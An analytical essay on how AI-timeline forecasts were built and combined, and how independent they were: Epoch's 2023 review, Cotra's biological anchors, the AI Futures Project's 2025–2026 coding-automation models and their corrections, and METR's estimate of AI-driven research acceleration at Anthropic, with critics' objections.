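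Besides calendar years, Davidson counted each 1% increase in total researcher-years as an attempt, which gives a probability of 8% by 2036, and each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system, which gives 15%. Under the last definition, doubling the computation counts as 70 attempts. Weighting the three definitions equally gives 9%, close to Davidson's final estimate of 8%.

The framework's main weakness, which Davidson acknowledged, is that it doesn't account for how close current systems are to AGI. A year of dramatic improvement that stops short of AGI counts as a failure, just like a year without progress. Davidson thought in 2021 that this made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI was still far from general. The same omission would make them too low once systems became much more capable.

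Each of the remaining models follows one historical or technical trend. The insights-based model starts from a guess about what fraction of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made and assumes that the rest will come at the steady rate seen since 1945. The phase-transition model uses Robin Hanson's work on how many times the economy doubled between past shifts to faster growth. The whole-brain-emulation model estimates when people will be able to scan a human brain and run it on a computer, so its forecast covers only one possible path to transformative AI.

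### How the choice of average matters

Epoch combined the models with a linear average because the models start from competing assumptions. It combined the judgments with the geometric mean of odds because each forecaster had already weighed the evidence as a whole.

The choice of weights and averaging rule matters a good deal for the model-based forecasts. Applying Epoch's weights to the five listed probabilities for 2050 gives 29% with a linear average and 24% with the geometric mean of odds. Equal weights with a linear average give 20%. The results vary even more across individual staff members' weights. One gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83, which implies about 41% by 2050, and another gave it 0.14, which implies 16%. For the judgment-based forecasts, Epoch's weights give 57% under both rules, and equal weights with a linear average give 53%.

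Epoch's published total for the models in 2050 is 27% rather than 29% because they fitted a smooth curve to each forecast and then averaged the curves. This filled gaps where a forecaster had given only a few dates, but it also introduced errors. For 2030, the listed model probabilities average 6%, while the curves give 8%. The problem is bigger for Karnofsky, who had said only that the chance by 2036 was "more than 10%". Epoch first entered this as exactly 10%. When a reader objected, they dropped the point and fitted the curve to his other two forecasts, for 2060 and 2100. The new curve gives 24% by 2030, and Epoch warned readers not to rely on it much.

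The linear average also assumes that only one model can be right. But brain emulation and ordinary AI training are separate paths, so both forecasts could be correct. If the forecasts of 47% and 25% were both correct and the paths were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed by 2050 would be 1 − 0.53 × 0.75, or 60%, whereas an average of the two can't exceed 47%. Because brain emulation has a weight of only 0.03, this assumption hardly affects Epoch's total.

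Epoch combined the models and the judgments separately, with a median of 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgments. It described the models as roughly "prior-forming", a starting point before considering other evidence, and the judgments as "posterior-forming", the view reached afterwards. If someone had read Cotra's report before making a forecast, averaging that forecast with the report would count the report twice. A reader pointed out that the midpoint of the two medians is 2067 and asked how much weight each group deserved. Epoch left that to readers, who could enter their own weights on its website.

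### How independent the forecasts were

Keeping the models and judgments in separate groups avoids some double counting, but the forecasts still overlapped a lot within and between the groups. Cotra appears in both, with half the weight among the models and 0.17 among the judgments. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) wrote that the model's results were close to her overall view when she finished it, and she had set the weights on the anchors herself. Her personal forecast of 2022 is largely the same model with revised inputs. Epoch's staff seem to have treated the two as related, since those who trusted the model more also tended to trust her personal forecast more (the correlation across the eight is about 0.6).

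Karnofsky based his forecast on several of the same works. His table of evidence in *AI Timelines* lists a survey of AI researchers with even odds by about 2060, biological anchors with even odds by about 2055, and semi-informative priors with 20% by 2100. His own forecast of even odds by 2060 is close to the first two. He was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, which had produced both leading models. He agreed with critics that the discussion was too small and insular.

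Samotsvety chose its members partly for their results on Metaculus. Samotsvety (2023) also adapted its definition of AGI from a Metaculus question, and made the forecast at Epoch's request. Some members still gave substantial weight to semi-informative priors and Laplace's rule. Samotsvety and Metaculus account for 63% of the weight among the judgments, and adding Cotra brings the share to 80%. The medians of these three forecasts fall between 2039 and 2043, but people who read the same reports can be expected to agree that closely.

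One reader of the review complained that most of the forecasts came from an echo chamber. Karnofsky and Cotra influenced each other in conversation, and the Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasters already took biological anchors into account. The reader asked whether the weights corrected for this overlap. The published method does not correct for it, because staff rated each forecast on its own merits rather than on what it added to the others.

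The reader responded by putting much more weight on outside views such as semi-informative priors. These depend less on other people's opinions about AI progress, but they are not fully independent of biological anchors. Davidson's highest estimate, 15% by 2036, comes from measuring effort by growth in computation, which is also the main driver in Cotra's model. Outside views may also have large errors because they ignore most of the evidence about AI.

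### Different targets and earlier judgments

The ten forecasts also refer to different events. In AXRP's interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster, so the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. Davidson meant AI that does virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, meant AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological progress.

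Samotsvety's definition uses a Turing test in which human judges do their best to tell the AI from a well-informed person who can consult experts. They note that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become economically valuable. But a system could pass the test years before the economy grew any faster, so it isn't clear whether this definition makes their date earlier or later than Cotra's. Differences in definition may explain some of both the agreement and the disagreement in the table.

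Epoch noted that the judgment-based forecasts generally gave earlier dates than the models, and suggested that the forecasters were using information the models left out, mainly recent progress in machine learning. Epoch could not tell whether the forecasters rejected the models' methods or accepted them but used different inputs.

Cotra explained why she moved her median to about 2040 while keeping the same framework. She decided that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, which is a lower threshold than she had used before. She also thought it more likely that training on short tasks would suffice, and she corrected her 2020 estimate of how much computation a dollar could buy, which had been almost ten times too low. Much of the gap between the model's median of 2052 and the later judgments of the early 2040s may therefore reflect two years of new evidence rather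 than a difference between models and people. Karnofsky's 2021 forecast has a median of 2060, later than the model's.

Samotsvety's forecast changed quickly too. In September 2022 its members gave AGI a 32% chance of arriving within 20 years. By January 2023 their average median was 2041 (2043 on Epoch's curves). They attributed the change to spending more time on the question, using current AI systems more, and shifting from base rates to thinking through AI progress year by year.

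### What has happened since

Several inputs to biological anchors can now be checked. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander concluded that Cotra had been roughly right about spending and the price of computation but had greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. She had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She had relied mainly on one study of image-recognition programs and adjusted its rate downwards, and she had said that she spent less time on this input than on any other major one.

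Combined with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computation (the amount available, adjusted for better algorithms) grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. A trillionfold increase takes about 22 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year, but about 12 at 10.7-fold. By contrast, Cotra had built variety into the anchors, where it mattered least. Alexander found that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain working on tasks of hours to days, barely changed the result.

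Davidson's 2023 extension of biological anchors, in which AI speeds up its own development, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put Epoch's newer growth figures into it, the model gave 2030. Nobody has yet been able to check how much computation transformative AI needs, so this result doesn't confirm the 2030 date. A commenter on Alexander's article also doubted that a better input would have changed Cotra's answer in 2020. If a result had looked unreasonably early, Cotra might have adjusted other inputs until it looked respectable, in which case the model was never independent of her judgment.

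Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts of near-term AI capabilities and found that most underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as advances they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

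Todd's own forecasts, made for a panel in August 2025, predicted faster progress than most but were still too low on two benchmarks. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. He expected 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. Todd writes that it seems to have solved one in September 2026.

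Even forecasters who follow AI closely underestimated its progress. In January 2026, the best measured model could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human expert around five hours. Cotra was by then at the testing organisation METR, and her median prediction was that this would rise to 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*). By 5 March, she already considered her forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative".

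These misses share a cause, so they are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent failures would be. Todd attributes many of his misses to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Someone who guessed wrong about that would have been too low on almost every benchmark. But the results weaken one reason for Epoch's weights. Staff trusted Samotsvety and Metaculus largely for their general forecasting records, and Samotsvety's record came mostly from questions that resolved within a year. Superforecasters had excellent records of the same kind and did worst on AI, although Samotsvety's timelines were much shorter than superforecasters' usually were.

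The date of transformative AI remains unresolved. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Cotra defines transformative AI by those effects. A forecaster can greatly underestimate progress on benchmarks and still have a reasonable date for a tenfold rise in economic growth, if businesses take many years to make full use of AI. The underestimates of benchmark progress are a reason to move the date earlier, but they don't show by how much.

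Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports AGI forecasts that the panel Todd joined made in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts, with the middle half of the experts' probability between 2039 and 2065.

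The same survey asked how long a software task AI could complete by the end of 2026 with an 80% success rate. Experts and superforecasters predicted about three and a half hours, and METR measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed.

The experts' 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying the 80% chance that it does by 50% gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, between Epoch's 27% for models and 57% for judgments. Without that assumption, the experts' median would be in the late 2050s, more than ten years later than the median of the judgments Epoch combined in 2023. The panel's definition is stricter than most of those in Epoch's review, and different people answered, so the gap doesn't mean that people now expect AGI later than they did. Panel members who rated AI's likely impact by 2040 in both 2025 and 2026 gave higher ratings the second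 time, and superforecasters raised theirs about twice as much as experts did.

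## The AI Futures Project's forecasts, 2025 and 2026

The AI Futures Project is a small research group that publishes its forecasting models and revises them every few months. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence within the year. The group has since estimated the date of automated coding by several methods, and the results have sometimes agreed closely.

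### Two models and three outsiders

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder". With 5% of its computing budget, the company could run 30 copies of this AI for every human research engineer, and each copy would do coding tasks 30 times faster than the best engineer.

Lifland and Jurkovic's first model extends the trend in METR's measure of the length of software tasks AI can complete. In early 2025, a leading model succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person 15 minutes, and they assumed that this length doubled every 4.5 months. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need to complete tasks that take a person ten working years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic thought six-week tasks would be enough. Getting from 15 minutes to ten working years takes about 16 doublings, or six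 years at a constant rate. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, which would cut the six years to three. The model also accounts for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

The second model, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It estimates when AI will match the best humans on these tasks, then adds time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as handling large codebases, following vague instructions and working on several projects at once. Lifland's median estimates for these gaps add up to about 42 months at the 2024 rate of progress. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also gave estimates.

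| Forecast of a superhuman coder (median and 80% range) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, April 2025 | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | |
| Task length, revised May 2025 | 2029 (2026 to 2052) | | |
| Benchmarks and gaps, April 2025 | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Benchmarks and gaps, revised May 2025 | 2030 (2026 to 2095) | | |
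| All things considered, April 2025 | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

Lifland's two models gave medians only a year apart, but they share some inputs and assumptions. The largest gap in the second model, which accounts for 18 of its 42 months, comes from the same trend in task length that drives the first. Both models also allow for AI speeding up research. FutureSearch's forecasters used the same list of gaps but estimated that most were larger, with medians totaling about 75 months. Their median date from the second model was four years later than Lifland's, a bigger difference than the one year between his two models.

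### titotal's critique and the corrections

Lifland revised both models in May 2025 after receiving feedback, and the revision moved each median two years later. In June a pseudonymous blogger, titotal, published a long critique of both. One of its main objections was to the accelerating curve in the task-length model. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total. Task length therefore becomes infinite by the end of 2028, almost regardless of what AI can do today. An AI that could manage only 15-second tasks today would reach ten-year tasks less than four months after one that could manage 15-minute tasks. With a constant doubling time, the gap would be more than two years.

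titotal also pointed out that other curves fit the same few measurements and give very different dates, and objected to how the models handled AI's contribution to research. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed an error in that last part. Suppose AI makes progress 1.1 times as fast now and will make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder exists. They had meant to interpolate the excess over 1, which gives a multiplier of 1.87 halfway there. The code interpolated the whole multiplier and gave 3.06. This had made the median about nine months too early. They also added a disclaimer that the forecast relied heavily on intuitive judgment.

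That month the group replaced both models with a new one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old models had, largely because it forecast less help from AI before then.

Lifland said his own median had been 2030 all along, later than his model's output of December 2028, because he had added time for mistakes he couldn't identify. The coding error was the kind of mistake he had allowed for. In August 2026 he wrote that he was glad he had added the time and that 2030 now looked more accurate. He based this judgment on a better model and on slower progress than *AI 2027* had predicted. No superhuman coder had arrived, so the forecasts couldn't yet be checked against an actual date.

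The new model's forecasts also depended on judgment. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. Part of the change came from newer measurements, which showed task length growing faster. But Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At his new doubling time of four months, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months. The model's structure also affected the forecasts. In February 2026, METR published Thomas Kwa's simplified version, which has eight parameters and put 99% automation of AI research and development in about 2032.

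### One model with three anchors

By August 2026 the group was forecasting the arrival of an "Automated Coder", a slightly weaker milestone than the superhuman coder. With an Automated Coder, the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used one model and three "anchors" to estimate when this milestone would arrive.

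The model forecasts effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms). Turning this forecast into a date requires an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, and each anchor is a way to estimate that amount. The first anchor is task length, as before, but nobody knows what task length corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite length does. The second is coding speedup, meaning how much faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. The third is the leading AI company's revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The AI Futures Project guessed how much revenue a company would have when it reached the milestone, and extrapolated to that level.

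Each author chose weights for the three anchors, and the model mixed the results. They gave coding speedup the most weight because it is easier to estimate how much faster an Automated Coder would make engineers than how much money it would earn.

The simplest version of Kokotajlo's speedup estimate starts from his view that AI was making engineers work twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would make them work 20 times as fast. It assumes that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If the doubling time is 3.5 months, the growth takes about 15 months and the date is November 2027.

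The 3.5-month doubling time came from surveys of Anthropic's staff. Staff reported a speedup of 1.25 times with a model from September 2025 and 4 times with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company began using internally in February 2026. The excess over 1 had grown twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, in about seven months, a doubling roughly every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the long-term trend in capabilities. They pointed out that the doubling time isn't affected if staff always exaggerate to the same degree. But the first figure was the median among 30 heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey, so some of the growth may come from comparing different groups.

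The starting speedup was uncertain too. A METR study had found a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 adds almost a year to Kokotajlo's estimate, and starting from 4, the survey figure, subtracts about eight months.

### How independent the anchors were

All three anchors produced similar dates. The AI Futures Project called this "somewhat encouraging" about the robustness of its forecasts, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. He wrote that the methods had produced basically the same answer, and had done so independently because he guessed the inputs before seeing the resulting dates. Guessing the inputs first guards against adjusting them until the dates match.

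But the anchors mainly determine one quantity, the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires. All three rely on the same forecast of when a company will have that much compute, a weakness they share with Cotra's biological anchors. Their data also overlap, because the speedup anchor draws on Anthropic's staff surveys and the revenue anchor draws on its sales.

The same people also chose all the inputs. In a footnote, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They had tried not to look at results while choosing the inputs, but Lifland had seen the output of the simple speedup model before he set his own speedup inputs. With this much overlap, the three anchors together may provide little more evidence than one would alone.

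The final forecasts differed much more than the anchors did. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, with an 80% range from June 2027 to October 2070. Part of the difference arose because Lifland again added time, outside the model, for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. Still, three people using the same model and anchors disagreed by more than two years, so the close match between Kokotajlo's three dates is better evidence of what he assumed than of when the milestone will arrive.

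Kokotajlo's fourth method was to compare real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace, later revised to 75%. If progress continued at 75% of that pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% it would arrive in early 2028. Kokotajlo saw this as further convergence and moved his forecast a month earlier. This method uses a wider range of evidence, but coding speedup is one of the quantities it grades, and Kokotajlo had helped write the scenario.

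### METR's estimate of the pace of progress

Less than three months later, an outside measurement differed from what the model shared by all three anchors had predicted. METR staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

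In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. By METR's two estimates, AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase in pace, or 0.72, so AI alone raises the pace from 1 to about 1.7. Even Kokotajlo's August model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

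The surprise concerned the pace of progress in 2026, so the August arrival dates for the Automated Coder remain untested. But the surprise does show that the agreement between the three anchors guaranteed little. All three relied on the same model of how AI speeds up research, so their agreement couldn't reveal an error in that model.

The gap is even larger for researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much faster researchers would have to work for AI to double overall progress. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in its report.) Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more training compute, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour would have to speed up by the square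 of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the estimate to about ten times. In August, Kokotajlo had put the speedup for coding alone at two times, and his trend would not have reached ten until the end of 2027.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff had reported a speedup of about 12 times, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her estimate of ten. These two estimates are more independent than the August anchors, because Cotra's comes from benchmark scores and the staff's from impressions of their own work. But both concern the same company, and Cotra's assumes that computing power for experiments had followed its usual trend.

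METR's own estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. If AI causes 80% of that acceleration, it raises the pace by a factor of only 1.3. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR's investigators found most informative.

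A surprising measurement can mean that the model is wrong, the measurement is wrong, or both. Suppose someone accepted the model's 4% probability that the speedup was 1.7 or more, and thought METR's findings were five times as likely if it was than if it wasn't. Their odds would rise from 1:24 to 5:24, a probability of 17%. To believe in the speedup, they would still need either much stronger evidence or a good reason to distrust the model. The AI Futures Project mostly distrusted the model and began looking for what was wrong with it.

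### New routes to a Superhuman AI Researcher

The November update forecast when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive, a later milestone than the Automated Coder. It is reached roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the best human ones and no AI. Under Kokotajlo's August model, it had a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, all the authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They named METR's report as the biggest single reason for the change and supported the new dates with six lines of argument.

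| Route | Date | Main source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulated futures with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 | METR's estimate |
| Straight-line growth in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 | The recent pace of progress |
| Growth in research speedup per point of capability | July or December 2027 | The recent acceleration, plus staff self-reports for the December date |
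| Tom Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Assumes that better software alone can drive accelerating progress |
| Growth in the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 | A graph published by Anthropic |
| Exponential growth in labour speedup | Mid-2028 | Staff self-reports |

The six calculations are very different, but almost all of them start from the same fact, that research at one company seems to have sped up sharply within a year. Their dates span about a year and a half, and this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the calculations were independent. If METR's estimate is too high, the first three dates are probably too early. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate more than they used to, the last one is too early as well. The calculations mainly show what follows if the acceleration is real and continues, and they add little evidence that it is real.

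Another problem with the earliest date is that it comes from keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's result, which was unlikely under the model. Those futures are unusual, and in the typical one AI already had the research judgment of a median human researcher by September 2026. Also requiring a speedup of 1.2 in May moved the date later, because the speedup was then growing more slowly.

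### Objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, then changed his mind. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but not growth in the compute used for experiments. If experiment compute rose to twice its trend level, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. A company whose researchers were getting faster would have good reason to buy more compute for experiments.

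Tadepalli also doubted the self-reports. He used a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, if AI made researchers seven times as fast, giving up AI would slow a company's progress as much as losing 91% of its compute for experiments, since 7^(−0.55/0.45) is 0.09. Tadepalli suspected that Anthropic's researchers would rather give up AI than lose that much compute. OpenAI had asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute. In the same model, this implies a labour speedup of 0.7^(−0.45/0.55), or about 1.3.

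This third estimate is useful because it is based on what people would trade for AI instead of how fast they feel. It probably understates the total effect, since OpenAI's question compared the latest AI with GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. The answers also came from a different company. But 1.3 is so far below Cotra's ten and the self-reported 12 that these factors are unlikely to explain the whole difference, and it makes the agreement between those two figures much less reassuring.

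A week later, Tadepalli (2026) estimated in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI caused less than half of the acceleration. If AI caused exactly half, it would be raising the pace by a factor of 1.45 instead of 1.7. This would most weaken the first route in the table, which depends on how much of the acceleration AI caused. The straight-line extrapolation uses the recent pace regardless of its cause, so it would still hold if the company could keep expanding its experiments at the same rate.

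Other readers accepted more of the update. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that timelines should be shorter but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026), whose toy model is among the six routes, treated the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. A shortage of compute for experiments could still slow that acceleration.

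The November forecast also casts doubt on Lifland's August assessment of his 2025 judgment. A company that could do without human researchers could presumably do without human coders. If that happens in 2027, Lifland's date of 2030 was too late, and so was the model's date of December 2028, even though an error had moved the model's date nine months earlier.
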